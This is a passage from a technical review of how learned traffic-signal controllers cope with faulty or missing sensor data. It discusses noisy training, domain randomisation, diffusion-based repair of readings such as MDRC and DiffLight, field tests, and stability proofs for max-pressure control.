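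The next table shows the average reward at several noise levels, each of which is roughly the largest error, measured in vehicles. The reward is negative and depends on queue lengths, with an extra penalty for lanes that stay full, so values closer to zero are better. All controllers also received the current phase, and some received loop data, which Tan and colleagues assumed to be free of error.

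| Inputs | Training | Noise 0 | Noise 2 | Noise 5 | Noise 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queues only | Exact | −2.4 | −5.0 | −8.3 | −9.2 |
| Queues only | Noisy | −6.9 | −4.7 | −3.7 | −3.5 |
| Queues and loop activations | Exact | −3.1 | −2.5 | −4.3 | −5.6 |
| Queues and loop activations | Noisy | −5.0 | −3.6 | −2.7 | −2.8 |
| Queues, activations and speeds | Exact | −4.3 | −11.5 | −12.6 | −13.4 |
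| Queues, activations and speeds | Noisy | −3.6 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −3.1 |

For the controller that used only queue lengths, training with noise more than halved the penalty at noise level 5 but nearly tripled it when the queue lengths were exact. Training with noise began to help at an error of about two vehicles for this controller, and closer to three for the one that also used loop activations. An agency with good detectors could therefore lose performance by choosing a controller trained with noise, which is meant to be safer.

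One possible reason a controller does worse with better data is that errors can't push a count below zero, so they raise the average reading for an empty lane. If five vehicles is three standard deviations of the error at noise level 5, an empty lane shows about 0.7 vehicles on average. A controller trained on such readings may fail to respond to a real queue of one or two vehicles.

The comparison with all three kinds of input misleadingly shows no loss of performance from noisy training. Tan and colleagues suspect that the controllers with exact training had not finished learning. In another set of runs with exact queues, the same type of controller had a median reward of −2.4 after exact training and −3.6 after noisy training. The average favoured noisy training only because a few of the controllers with exact training did very badly, the worst scoring −31.8.

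Tan and colleagues also tested truck-related errors, which neither group had trained on. A truck can hide cars from a camera or trigger a loop several times. In the simulation, each approaching truck could disturb the count only in its own direction. The table lists median rewards for exact training first, then for noisy training.

| Trucks | Camera undercounts | Loop overcounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2.9, −4.0 | −3.0, −3.8 |
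| 5% | −4.2, −4.7 | −3.9, −4.5 |
| 10% | −9.5, −7.4 | −12.3, −5.5 |
| 20% | −22.3, −16.2 | −30.2, −18.0 |

A typical run went better after exact training when trucks made up at most 5% of traffic. But with overcounting loops and 5% trucks, the worst run scored −186 after exact training and −6.6 after noisy training. At low error rates, noisy training therefore helped mainly by preventing rare breakdowns, and a city might reasonably accept slightly longer queues on ordinary days to avoid them.

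Even after training with noise, rewards became much worse when trucks made up 20% of vehicles. Tan and colleagues report only one error-free result, not one for each share of trucks, so some of this decline may come from the trucks themselves, which take up more road.

### Randomising the whole simulator

A controller can also fail on the street because real drivers behave differently from simulated ones, or because the simulated junction has the wrong dimensions. Domain randomisation, a method from robotics, varies many features of the simulator at once, in the hope that the real junction will resemble just another variation. Müller and Sabatelli (2023), in *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, applied this method to a junction in Lemgo, Germany.

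At the start of each simulated hour, they drew new values for driver behaviour, vehicle properties, traffic volume and sensor error. The simulated cameras missed between 0 and 6% of vehicles, mistook up to 6% of moving vehicles for waiting ones, and sometimes reported waiting times that were too short. If μ stands for one such set of values and M for the distribution it comes from, training looks for the decision rule π that maximises

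$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim M}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\Big]$$

which is the average of the total discounted reward over all variations. The average gives little weight to rare conditions. If one training hour in a hundred has a dead camera, those hours make up only 1% of what the training tries to improve.

For the test, Müller and Sabatelli rebuilt the junction in a different traffic simulator, with more accurate dimensions and a different driving model. They used three sets of sensor error rates withheld from training. They also tried meta-learning, which is meant to produce a starting rule that can adapt to a new environment after a little further training. The table gives averages over lanes or crosswalks.

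| Training | Queue | Longest vehicle wait | Pedestrian wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.7 m | 206 s | 3.5 s |
| Domain randomisation | 10.0 m | 137 s | 3.4 s |
| Meta-learning | 9.4 m | 98 s | 4.9 s |
| Meta-learning with five more hours of training | 9.5 m | 101 s | 4.7 s |

Domain randomisation cut the longest vehicle wait by a third without making pedestrians wait longer. Meta-learning helped vehicles even more, but pedestrians waited about 40% longer. Meta-learning's further training did not improve results on average, and Müller and Sabatelli suggest this was because the reward was computed from noisy readings. This fits the earlier example, in which a controller learns the wrong behaviour from a camera that undercounts one queue.

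These results do not show how much of the gain comes from randomised sensor errors, because Müller and Sabatelli varied everything together and did not test the controllers with perfect sensors. They also did not compare the controllers with fixed-time or actuated control. The error rates used in the test were withheld from training but came from the same ranges, so the test did not cover larger errors or new kinds of error. A miss rate of up to 6% is realistic for a camera in fair weather, but the training never included a dead camera or detections of vehicles that weren't there.

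Al Rafi and colleagues have since tested domain randomisation against dead detectors. At a single junction in Tempe, they measured how much longer trips took in a simulation representing the real street than in the training simulation. For PressLight with ordinary training, the gap was 26 seconds when each detector had a 20% chance of being dead, 93 seconds at 50% and 282 seconds at 70%. With domain randomisation, it was 26, 65 and 88 seconds. Randomisation therefore made no difference at 20%, a failure rate that a reasonably maintained junction might have, but kept the gap much smaller at extreme rates.

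A learned controller that avoids a collapse isn't always better than fixed-time control. Trips under ordinary PressLight took about 143 seconds in the training simulation. If the randomised version matched that time, its trips would have taken about 208 seconds with half the detectors dead, compared with 198 seconds under fixed-time control.

The best method also depended on the location. With 5% of detectors dead at Tempe, DARLA, which first learns a compressed description of the readings, had the largest gap of the six transfer methods, at 157 seconds. On a second network, Bullhead, it had the smallest, at 21 seconds. Ordinary PressLight was already slower than fixed-time control there at 5%, with trips taking 211 seconds rather than 183. A method's success at a junction in one city is therefore not a good enough reason to choose it for another city.

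### Two learned rules instead of one

RGLight, the design by Shi and colleagues, became more tolerant of errors without training on sensor faults. It combines two rules that learn from the same kind of experience. One learns ordinary action values, and the other uses distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole range of possible future rewards and then averages over it. Its training also gives less weight to extreme surprises, which Shi and colleagues think may make it less sensitive to unusual situations.

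RGLight converts each rule's action values into scores that add up to 1, then combines them:

$$\text{score}(a)=0.6\,\text{score}_{\text{standard}}(a)+0.4\,\text{score}_{\text{distributional}}(a)$$

Each second, the controller either keeps the current phase or switches to the next. Suppose that, because of a missing reading, the standard rule scores switching at 0.55, while the distributional rule scores it at 0.30. The combined score is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.45, which is below 0.5, so the controller keeps the phase. Combining the rules helps only if they make different mistakes. If the missing reading pushed both scores above 0.5, the controller would still switch.

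With 20, 40 and 60% of vehicle speeds and positions missing, average travel time under RGLight was 51, 55 and 58% of the fixed-time figure in Manhattan, and 75, 86 and 92% in Luxembourg. With 60% missing, IGRL, which uses the standard rule alone, had travel times of 67% of the fixed-time figure in Manhattan and 110% in Luxembourg.

On a synthetic network with complete sensor data, the combined controller, RGLight, produced almost the same travel times as IGRL in normal traffic and 17% shorter ones in heavy traffic. Its main drawback is the extra computation, since designers have to train and run two networks.

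Shi and colleagues did not test the distributional rule alone with missing data, so its contribution is hard to separate from that of RGLight, which combines it with the standard rule. They compared all three with complete data on networks of different sizes. The distributional rule did better in small, busy networks and the standard rule in larger, quieter ones, while RGLight was best in most cases. In one small network, the standard rule switched phases 3.6 times as often as the distributional rule and caused gridlock, while the distributional rule switched too rarely to let enough traffic through. RGLight's switching rate lay between them. This suggests that RGLight works partly by correcting switching problems unrelated to sensors.

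It is also unclear how RGLight would perform if a whole lane disappeared from the data, since these tests removed only speeds and positions.

### Memory and messages from neighbours

Hu and colleagues designed HALight to handle missing lane data. Each junction has its own neural network, fitted to that junction's lanes and phases, with a memory that carries information from one decision to the next. The memory can help the network identify a failed detector, for instance when a lane reads zero for ten minutes during rush hour.

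At every decision, each junction also sends its immediate neighbours a message of eight numbers that roughly indicates what it is likely to do. The receiving junction weights each message by the sender's estimated relevance. A junction that has lost a lane's data may therefore still have some information about the traffic heading towards it. The lanes with missing data changed every simulated hour, so the networks also learned to cope with many different gaps.

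The table compares how HALight and controllers that lack some of its parts perform in heavy traffic. It gives average travel time in seconds with 0, 20 and 40% of lanes missing, first for the nine junctions in Xiasha and then for 16 junctions in Gudang, another part of Hangzhou.

| Controller | Xiasha | Gudang |
|---|---|---|
| One shared network with memory (deep Q-network) | 190, 288, failed | 304, 360, failed |
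| Separate networks with memory | 189, 211, 210 | 305, 314, 317 |
| Separate networks with memory, updated in turn | 190, 217, 213 | 305, 367, 392 |
| HALight, which adds messages | 189, 199, 208 | 304, 313, 314 |
| Fixed-time control | 212, 212, 212 | 333, 333, 333 |

HALight stayed ahead of fixed-time control on average with 40% of lanes missing, and it performed as well as the others with complete data. In Xiasha, however, its lead at 40% was very small, its travel time had a standard deviation of 28 seconds, and fixed-time control completed slightly more trips.

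The messages between junctions appear essential when HALight is compared with the row above it, but much less important when it is compared with separate networks that are not updated in turn. Updating in turn means that, during training, the junctions' networks change one after another, each taking the earlier changes into account. With missing data, this apparently made learning unstable, and the messages largely corrected the problem. In Gudang, a simpler design with separate networks and memory gets most of the benefit and needs no communication once installed. Memory also helped HALight, since waiting times were longer and more variable when Hu and colleagues removed it.

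The simulation favours all these controllers by omitting the yellow between phases, so a needless switch wastes no time. On the street, each extra switch caused by a flipped decision would waste several seconds.

### Errors left out of training

A controller trained on one error pattern may fail on another because it learns what readings usually mean under the first. In the work of Rodrigues and Azevedo and of Hu and colleagues, failed detectors always read zero during training, so a low count may be wrong but a high count is always right. A controller trained this way is likely to treat the readings as correct when a detector is stuck on or a camera reports constant calls in fog, though none of the studies described here has tested this.

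The amount of error in training matters as well as the kind. In moderate traffic in Xiasha, the version of HALight without messages took 250 seconds on average with 10% of lanes missing, but 194 seconds with 40% missing. A controller may learn to rely on its readings unless faults are frequent enough in training that it has to manage without them. If so, an agency can't assume that a controller trained with few faults will do well whenever faults are few.

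Some recent tests use errors that training left out. Hu and colleagues trained HALight with perfect communication, then tested it in heavy traffic with 40% of lanes missing while dropping up to half its messages or delaying them by up to five decisions. Average travel time changed by less than about 0.6 seconds. This suggests that the controller tolerates communication faults, but part of the reason may be that it makes little use of the messages.

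*CoordLight* (2026) describes a controller that uses detailed information about each queue, including the position of its leading vehicle. After training on exact data from Jinan and Hangzhou, the controller was tested with random position errors at scales of 10, 20 and 30 metres. Its performance declined gradually as the errors grew. The test added random errors to one measurement, so it doesn't show that the controller could handle a camera that misses an entire queue.

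Training on varied conditions is the obvious way to make a controller tolerate errors, though some of the evidence comes from changes in traffic rather than faulty sensors. Kwesiga and colleagues found that a controller trained on a single pattern of origins and destinations did worse on very different patterns, while one trained on several patterns still outperformed actuated control on new, dissimilar ones. Applying this approach to sensors would mean training with a mix of dead, stuck-on, biased and noisy detectors, and including some fault-free hours to limit the loss that Tan and colleagues measured.

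Retraining is another option when a fault is known and will last for weeks. Rodrigues and Azevedo took a controller trained on ordinary mornings and continued its training with a surge of traffic after an event. It adjusted within a couple of simulated four-hour episodes. They did not repeat this with a sensor fault, but an agency that knew which detector had failed could retrain the controller in a simulator and use conventional control until the new version was ready.

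## Can missing or corrupted readings be reconstructed before the controller uses them?

A designer can leave the controller unchanged and repair bad readings before they reach it, instead of training it to tolerate them. Software replaces each missing or suspect reading with an estimate (imputation), and the controller works as if every detector had reported. In simulation, this often removes much of the delay that faults cause, but in some tests trips took longer with repaired readings than with faulty ones.

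### Simple repairs

The simplest estimate is the last value received. If a lane held seven vehicles when its detector stopped reporting, the software keeps sending the controller a count of seven. This can bridge a gap of a few seconds, but if the next green clears the queue, the old count then acts like a stuck-on call.

Another option is to substitute a historical average, such as the lane's usual count at 8:15 on a weekday. This captures the morning peak but not the effect of an accident that day. It also misses the rise and fall of the queue within each signal cycle. If a queue swings between 0 and 12 vehicles, an average of 6 is wrong most of the time.

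Software can also estimate a lane's count from detectors at neighbouring junctions, which helps where a junction has never had detectors and so has no history. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) examины this case. Its main method estimates a lane's count as the average count one step earlier in the neighbouring lanes that feed it. If three such lanes held 9, 4 and 2 vehicles, the estimate is 5. The rule doesn't account for the signals in between, so the estimate is 5 whether those vehicles had a green or a red light.

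Mei and colleagues simulated 16 junctions in Hangzhou, 16 in a synthetic grid and 48 in New York, and hid up to a quarter of the junctions from the controllers. The table gives average travel time in seconds with 12.5% and then 25% of junctions hidden.

| Control at hidden junctions | Hangzhou | Synthetic | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable, no estimates | 363, 396 | 600, 574 | 727, 1,013 |
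| Max-pressure on estimated counts | 340, 383 | 699, 720 | 503, 1,219 |
| Shared learned rule on estimated counts | 331, 332 | 399, 661 | 216, 415 |
| Shared learned rule, also trained on estimates | 331, 331 | 361, 540 | 210, 317 |
| Fixed-time control at every junction | 609, 609 | 714, 714 | 1,100, 1,100 |

The first two rows use the same kind of learned controller at the observed junctions, so they best show what the estimates add. At the hidden junctions, max-pressure control on estimated counts did 3 to 6% better than fixed-time control in Hangzhou but 16 and 25% worse in the synthetic grid. In New York it did better with 12.5% of junctions hidden and worse with 25%. The shared rules did much better, but they also replaced the controllers at the observed junctions, so some of their gain may not come from the estimates. With 18.75% of the synthetic grid hidden, the first shared rule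 took 808 seconds, longer than fixed-time control at every junction.

The estimates get worse when two neighbouring junctions are both unobserved, because each estimate relies on readings from nearby junctions and some of those are then missing. In these tests, every method did worse except the one that ran the unobserved junctions on a timetable. Estimating missing readings is therefore less useful when an outage affects a whole district.

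### How a diffusion model fills a gap

More recent work replaces the average with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns what normal data look like by learning to remove noise. Training starts with a real record of traffic readings, x₀. The program mixes in random noise ε, a little more at each of, say, 100 steps:

$$x_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\varepsilon$$

The number ᾱ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, when hardly any of the record remains. The network receives the noisy record and the step number and learns to estimate the noise.

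Suppose the true count is 8, ᾱ is 0.64 and the noise is 1. The mixture is 0.8 × 8 + 0.6 × 1 = 7. If the network estimates the noise as 0.8, the implied count is (7 − 0.6 × 0.8)/0.8 = 8.15. The network can estimate the noise because it has learned which combinations of readings usually occur together.

The program generates a record by starting from pure noise. It estimates the noise, works out the implied clean record, mixes back slightly less noise than before, and repeats. A faster version skips most of the steps.

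Filling a gap requires one change. Suppose four lanes read 6, 4, nothing and 0. A mask m marks the known lanes with 1 and the missing lane with 0, and at every step the program combines two versions of the record:

$$x_{k-1}=m\odot x_{k-1}^{\text{known}}+(1-m)\odot x_{k-1}^{\text{generated}}$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes lane-by-lane multiplication. The known part is the real reading plus the right amount of noise for that step, and the network produces the generated part. The network therefore always estimates the third lane alongside the real values of the others, and the estimate settles on a count that usually occurs with 6, 4 and 0.

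The program can't hold any noisy readings fixed, so it instead treats the whole observation as a partly cleaned record and runs the noise-removal steps on it. This suits random scatter, but it probably does little about a camera that always misses 40% of a queue, because the resulting reading looks like ordinary light traffic.

### Repair and control in one model

*DiffLight* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses one diffusion model both to repair readings and to plan. At each junction, the model works on a sequence of eight readings, the latest five and the next three. It fills in missing past readings and generates future ones, guided towards futures with high rewards. A second network then predicts which phase would lead from the present reading to the next generated one, and the signal shows that phase. Training uses only logged data from other controllers, so it requires no experiments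 on live traffic.

When readings are missing, the rewards calculated from them are missing too. DiffLight does not fill in the missing rewards, because a zero could be mistaken for a real reward. With half of all readings missing at random, filling in zeros raised average travel time from 305 to 351 seconds in Hangzhou and from 290 to 374 seconds in Jinan.

The next table shows DiffLight's travel time in seconds as random losses increase. The fixed-time figures come from the MDRC tests on traffic datasets with the same names, so small differences between DiffLight and fixed-time control mean little.

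| Readings missing | Hangzhou 1 | Jinan 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 284 | 268 |
| 10% | 286 | 272 |
| 30% | 293 | 279 |
| 50% | 305 | 290 |
| 70% | 326 | 311 |
| 90% | 878 | 437 |
| Fixed-time control | 496 | 428 |

DiffLight performed only 7 or 8% worse with half the readings missing, but its performance collapsed between loss rates of 70% and 90%. This may be partly because its memory holds only five readings. If losses are independent, all five are missing 3% of the time at a 50% loss rate, 17% at 70% and 59% at 90%. DiffLight would probably do worse with a detector that stays dead for a week than with random losses, since its memory would soon hold nothing from that detector.

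Chen and colleagues also tested junctions that never report, which is closer to a long outage. With a quarter of junctions not reporting, DiffLight took 302 seconds on Hangzhou 1 and 330 on Jinan 1, and it beat all six alternatives, which filled in the missing data with neighbour averages. On Jinan 2 and Jinan 3, DiffLight took 325 and 342 seconds and lost to several of them, including an older diffusion planner that took 295 and 292.

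As with failure training, the amount of data missing during training matters. On Hangzhou 1, when four of the 16 junctions were silent in testing, trips took 22% longer under a model trained with one silent junction than under a model trained with four. When only one junction was silent in testing, the two models performed almost equally.

### Repair in front of an unchanged controller

A city may want to keep the controller it already has. *RobustLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a diffusion model only to restore the observation, which then goes to the existing controller. The paper reports an improvement of up to 50.43%, but this is the best case and doesn't establish the typical gain.

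MDRC, which has the same first author as RobustLight, addresses two of RobustLight's weaknesses. RobustLight needs a separate repair model for each city, and it is slow. In timing tests by Li and colleagues, it took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to fill in missing sensor readings, while MDRC took less than 0.09 seconds.

MDRC learns one repair model from several cities by a method named Reptile. Let θ be the shared model's parameters, and let φᵢ be the values they take after a little further training on city i. Reptile moves the shared values a small way towards the average of the city versions:

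$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\mu}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\varphi_i-\theta)$$

Suppose a parameter is 2.0, and training separately on two cities would move it to 2.6 and 2.2. With μ = 0.1, the update moves it to 2.04. Repeating this many times produces a model that needs little data to adapt to a new city.

MDRC's average travel times were 6.77% lower than RobustLight's under random noise and errors chosen to mislead the controller, and 12.75% lower when whole sensors failed. RobustLight also repairs readings, so neither figure measures MDRC's improvement over using unrepaired readings.

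The 12.75% also depends on how the tests are averaged. It matches the fall in total travel time across the 20 tests with max-pressure control and Advanced-MPLight, which gives the most congested tests the most weight. If every test counts equally, the figure is 9%. MDRC's advantage is also confined to severe outages. With Advanced-CoLight included, its total travel time was 16% lower than RobustLight's when half the sensors were disabled, but 2% higher when a quarter were disabled.

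The following table gives travel times in seconds with half the sensors disabled, first with RobustLight's repair and then with MDRC's. Without repair, all three controllers did worse than fixed-time control on every dataset.

| Traffic data | Fixed-time | Advanced-CoLight | Advanced-MPLight | Max-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 | 539, 649 | 878, 867 | 610, 432 |
| Jinan 2 | 369 | 351, 322 | 612, 559 | 756, 912 |
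| Jinan 3 | 383 | 417, 307 | 918, 655 | 571, 371 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 496 | 434, 415 | 825, 395 | 564, 440 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 407 | 454, 352 | 459, 355 | 447, 350 |

With MDRC, the controllers beat fixed-time control in nine of the fifteen cases, compared with two for RobustLight. In the other six, an agency would have done better with fixed-time control. The worst result was for max-pressure control on Jinan 2, at two and a half times the fixed-time figure. When only a quarter of the sensors were disabled, every controller using MDRC beat fixed-time control.

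Results under noise are just as uneven. On Jinan 1 with Gaussian noise, Advanced-CoLight took 317 seconds without repair, 328 with RobustLight and 282 with MDRC. On the same traffic with uniform noise, Advanced-MPLight took 363 seconds with RobustLight and 400 with MDRC. Across all tests with learned controllers, MDRC beat RobustLight in 36 of 40 comparisons under random noise. Under errors chosen to mislead the controller, RobustLight did better in at least 22 of 40, though often by only a few seconds.

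Repair can also make a controller perform worse. At the higher level of uniform noise, MDRC increased travel time under max-pressure control on four of the five datasets, by up to 4%. Max-pressure control already tolerates such noise well, so the errors that repair introduces can outweigh those it removes. At the lower noise level, max-pressure control without repair gave shorter travel times than Advanced-CoLight with MDRC on four of the five datasets. For a junction with noisy sensors, changing the controller may be cheaper than repairing the data.

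In Cologne, MDRC removed 20 to 53% of the travel time that noise added, across both kinds of noise and both controllers. Under Gaussian noise, it cut the learned controller's travel time from 67.5 to 62.2 seconds, about 40% of the way back to the noise-free 54.4 seconds.

### Moving a repair model to another city

MDRC was not trained on Cologne's traffic and was given only 50 samples from there before the results above. Li and colleagues also transferred repair models between Jinan and Hangzhou, with and without 100 samples from the new city. On Hangzhou 1 with Gaussian noise, Advanced-CoLight took 513 seconds without repair and 684 seconds with a repair model trained only on Jinan. Adding the 100 Hangzhou samples cut this to 354 seconds. A repair model trained without local data can therefore be worse than none, but a small amount of local data may be enough to correct it.

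Local data did not always help. With one sensor in four disabled on Jinan 1, Advanced-MPLight took 552 seconds without repair, 563 with the transferred model and 639 after it had learned from local samples. Transfer to a New York network of 192 junctions also failed when sensors were missing. Li and colleagues suggest that the controller there, which combines information from many junctions, spread errors from a few junctions whose readings were badly repaired.

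The samples must come from working detectors, so an agency should collect them before any detectors fail. It can't collect these samples at a junction where half the detectors have been broken for months.

### Tests with physical equipment

Li and colleagues tested MDRC outside simulation in two ways. The first test used an hour of morning-peak data from a real junction, where twelve detector channels each gave a reading every second. The researchers removed the readings from half the channels and had MDRC reconstruct them from the other channels, the four preceding readings and the previous signal phase. Because all the detectors had been working, the researchers could compare each estimate with the recorded value.

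MDRC's estimates were much closer to the truth than the incomplete record, and closer still after some training on local data. But the incomplete record is a very weak baseline. A historical average would also have beaten it, and the test did not compare MDRC with one or with any other simple repair. The test covered only one hour at one junction, and it can't show how the estimates would affect delay, because the signals had already run when the record was made.

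In the second test, four radars at a junction sent detections to a roadside computer, which turned them into counts of moving and waiting vehicles in each lane. The counts went over fibre to a server, where the FuzzyLight controller recommended a phase. The roadside computer checked the recommendation against the signal plan and timing limits before passing it to a commercial signal controller, which kept control of the final timing.

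The system ran for 9.16 hours and 32,389 one-second cycles. It had a decision available in all but 69 cycles (99.79% availability) and never recommended a phase outside the plan. The published figures don't include when those 69 cycles occurred. Scattered misses would each have delayed a decision by a second, but consecutive ones would have left the junction without fresh decisions for over a minute.

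The run showed that the parts work together and respond quickly enough. It didn't compare delay with and without repair, and it involved no reported sensor faults. Li and colleagues timed MDRC separately, at about 28 milliseconds on the same type of server, and added the 10 milliseconds that the rest of the system needed. The total of 38 milliseconds therefore leaves out any slowdown when everything runs at once, but this hardly matters because each cycle lasts 1,000 milliseconds.

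### Faults that nobody has flagged

MDRC relies on a separate monitor to flag wrong readings, and most of its tests apply the repair directly to the corrupted readings, as if the monitor never failed. The formula above for missing sensors also needs a source for its mask. If a stuck-on detector isn't flagged, the program holds its false count fixed and adjusts the estimates for the missing lanes to fit it, so the repair can spread the error to other lanes.

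One set of simulations relaxes the assumption. With half the sensors missing, the monitor detected only 60% or 80% of the missing channels, and the rest stayed at zero. The table gives average travel times in seconds from three trials each. The Hangzhou figures are for a model with some local training.

| Missing channels flagged | Jinan 1 | Hangzhou 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 704 | 667 |
| 60% | 485 | 585 |
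| 80% | 386 | 536 |
| Fixed-time control | 428 | 496 |

Partial repair was better than none in both cities, but it beat fixed-time control in only one case, Jinan 1 with 80% of the missing channels flagged. Whether a learned controller is worth keeping on can evidently depend on repairing the last fifth of the faults.

In these trials the monitor never flagged a working detector, but real monitors do. When faults are rare, false flags can outnumber true ones. Suppose 1% of readings are faulty, and a monitor flags 80% of those and 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 readings it flags 80 faulty ones and 495 good ones, so 86% of repairs replace a correct reading with an estimate. How much this worsens signal control depends on how accurate the estimates are, and nobody has measured it for MDRC.

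### Plausible but false traffic

A diffusion model fills a gap with traffic that resembles its training data. Suppose the detector on a side street has failed. About six vehicles usually wait there at this hour, but tonight a concert has ended and 25 are waiting. If the other detectors' readings don't reflect the extra traffic, the model will probably fill in about six.

An estimate of 6 is better for drivers than a zero because the street still gets some green, but it is harder to recognise as wrong. A lane that reads zero throughout the rush hour looks suspicious to an operator, whereas a reconstructed count rises and falls as a real one would. If the software shows repaired values without marking them, a dead detector could go unnoticed for longer, and the repair works worst on long outages.

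A diffusion model could give some warning of this, because running it several times from different random noise produces several reconstructions. If they range from 2 to 25 vehicles, the other readings evidently don't determine the count, and the controller could fall back on a timetable for that approach. MDRC passes on only one reconstruction, which the controller treats like any other reading. Even with several reconstructions, the range would be too narrow if the training data contained no concert nights.

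Some detectors hold cars at red while a slow pedestrian finishes crossing. Reconstructed readings should never replace readings from these detectors, because typical traffic at that hour can't show whether someone is still on the crossing. When such a detector fails, the safe response is to allow enough time in every cycle for a slow pedestrian to cross.

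## What can be proved about control under sensor error?

Experiments show how particular controllers coped with particular faults. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including faults nobody has simulated, but it matters which property the proof guarantees. Stability means that queues don't grow without limit. An unchanged decision means that the controller picks the phase it would have picked on the true state. Limited delay means that drivers lose at most a stated amount of time.

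Max-pressure control has a stability proof that still holds under some sensor errors. Mathematicians have tools for proving that a neural network's decision stays the same despite small input errors, but nobody appears to have applied them to a traffic signal, and no published result gives a useful limit on delay. All of this work concerns the choice of phase, and so efficiency, and does not cover a detector that protects a slow pedestrian.

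### A stability theorem for inexact queues

Each change of phase takes 3 to 8 seconds, during which almost no vehicles move. Plain max-pressure control ignores this lost time and can switch whenever another phase has a higher pressure. *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling for Multi-Hop Networked Transportation Systems With Switch-Over Delay* (Hsieh, Liu and colleagues, 2017) adds a bias towards the current phase. If the bias is 20% and the current phase has a pressure of 10, another phase must exceed 12 before the controller switches. All junctions also make a fresh choice of phase at the same time, at intervals that get longer as more vehicles wait in the network.

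Let Q(t) be the true queue for one turning movement at time t, and Q†(t) the controller's estimate. The theorem requires a fixed number B such that

$$|Q(t)-Q^{\dagger}(t)|\le B$$

for every movement at every moment. The controller then keeps the average queue finite under any demand that some controller could serve with a little capacity to spare. It doesn't need to know B. The proof uses nothing about the errors except their size, so they may persist for weeks or affect every detector at once.

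The result also holds when some junctions run on a timetable, as long as the timetable gives every movement slightly more green time than its average demand requires. An agency could therefore put a junction with a failed detector on such a timetable without losing the guarantee for the network.

The theorem assumes that sensor error never exceeds the limit B, but a field test can only show that errors stay below some limit with high probability. The theorem also requires that average demand is constant and that the controller has the average discharge rates. Its assumptions about queues and turning ratios are the same as in the classic max-pressure proof.

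### Why the queues stay finite

The proof tracks the sum of the squares of all queues, which rises steeply when any queue gets long. *C-MP* (2024), a paper on coordinated max-pressure control, gives the simplest version of the argument, taken from Varaiya's 2013 proof. If X(t) lists the queues at time t, ‖X(t)‖² is the sum of their squares and |X(t)| is the total number of waiting vehicles, it is enough to find positive constants k and ε such that

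$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|X(t+1)\|^2-\|X(t)\|^2\;\big|\;X(t)\,\big]\;\le\; k-\varepsilon\,|X(t)|$$

When more than k/ε vehicles are waiting, the right-hand side is negative, so the sum of squares tends to fall. The long-run average number of waiting vehicles can't exceed k/ε.

A junction with two approaches shows what sensor error does to this inequality. Suppose five vehicles arrive on each approach between decisions, a green serves up to 12, and the controller serves the longer measured queue. If the true queues are x₁ and x₂, the sum of squares changes by at most

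$$2\cdot 5^2+12^2+2\cdot 5\,(x_1+x_2)-2\cdot 12\,x_{\text{served}}$$

With exact counts, the controller serves the longer queue, which holds at least half the vehicles. The change is then at most 194 − 2(x₁ + x₂), so k is 194, ε is 2, and the average total queue is at most 97.

If each count can be wrong by up to B, the controller may serve the shorter queue, but only if the two queues differ by at most 2B. This adds at most 2 × 12 × 2B = 48B to k and leaves ε unchanged. The limit on the average total becomes 97 + 24B vehicles, which is still finite.

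Hsieh and colleagues need a longer version of this argument because a junction in their model may switch several times between the common decision points, but B plays the same role. An error of B in each queue can make a movement's pressure wrong by 2B, because the upstream and downstream queues may be wrong in opposite directions. This enlarges constants in the inequality, but the term that shortens long queues still dominates.

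*Adaptive model predictive control for traffic signal timing with unknown demand* (2025) presents the same inequality alongside a more general idea called practical stability. A system is practically stable if, under disturbances of limited size, it stays within a region whose size depends on the size of the disturbances.

These limits are very loose. With exact counts, the two queues in the example settle at 5 and 10, a total of 15. If errors of up to three vehicles flip the decision whenever possible, the total settles into a pattern of 18 and 20. The proof allows average totals of up to 97 in the first case and 169 in the second.

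The average wait is the average queue divided by the arrival rate. If decisions are 30 seconds apart, one vehicle arrives every three seconds, so a limit of 169 vehicles on the average queue means an average wait of at most 507 seconds. In the pattern of 18 and 20, the average wait is about 57 seconds. The stability proof does limit delay at this simple junction, but the limit is too loose for an engineer to use.

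The limit also depends on spare capacity. In the example, each green can serve two more vehicles than arrive between decisions, and each vehicle of error adds 24 to the limit. If arrivals rise from 5 to 5.9 per approach, the spare capacity falls to 0.2 vehicles and each vehicle of error adds 240.

### Errors that grow with the queue

Many common faults break the theorem's main assumption because their errors have no fixed limit.

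| Error in a queue count | Size with 20 vehicles waiting | Size with 100 vehicles waiting | Fixed limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error of at most three vehicles | Up to 3 | Up to 3 | Yes |
| Five false vehicles in every count | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Reading arrives a minute late | The change during that minute | The change during that minute | Yes |
| Exactly 20% of vehicles missed | 4 | 20 | No |
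| Dead detector that reads zero | 20 | 100 | No |
| Count stuck at five | 15 | 95 | No |

Delay meets the condition because a limited number of vehicles can arrive or leave in a minute. A drifting queue estimate doesn't meet it. In the earlier example of two detectors with different miss rates, the estimate gained a false vehicle every 36 seconds, which adds up to 100 vehicles after an hour without a reset.

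Failing the condition doesn't prove that queues will grow forever. Another stability theorem from Hsieh and colleagues covers controllers that multiply each queue by its own fixed positive weight. A camera that always counts exactly 60% of a queue has the same effect as a weight of 0.6, so the system stays stable. Drivers on that approach still wait longer, because their queue has to reach 15 before it counts as much as a queue of 9 elsewhere. Hsieh and colleagues omit most of the proof for lack of space, but they name the modified sum of squares it uses.

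Real detectors don't miss exactly the same share of vehicles each time. If a detector misses each vehicle independently with 20% probability, the standard deviation of its count is 4 vehicles in a queue of 100 and 8 in a queue of 400. The standard deviation also has no fixed limit, but it grows more slowly than the queue, so the inequality above should still hold with a different k.

*Transit-MP* (2025) proves stability when only some vehicles are connected and report their positions. The proof requires the share of vehicles that report to be the same on every road in the network.

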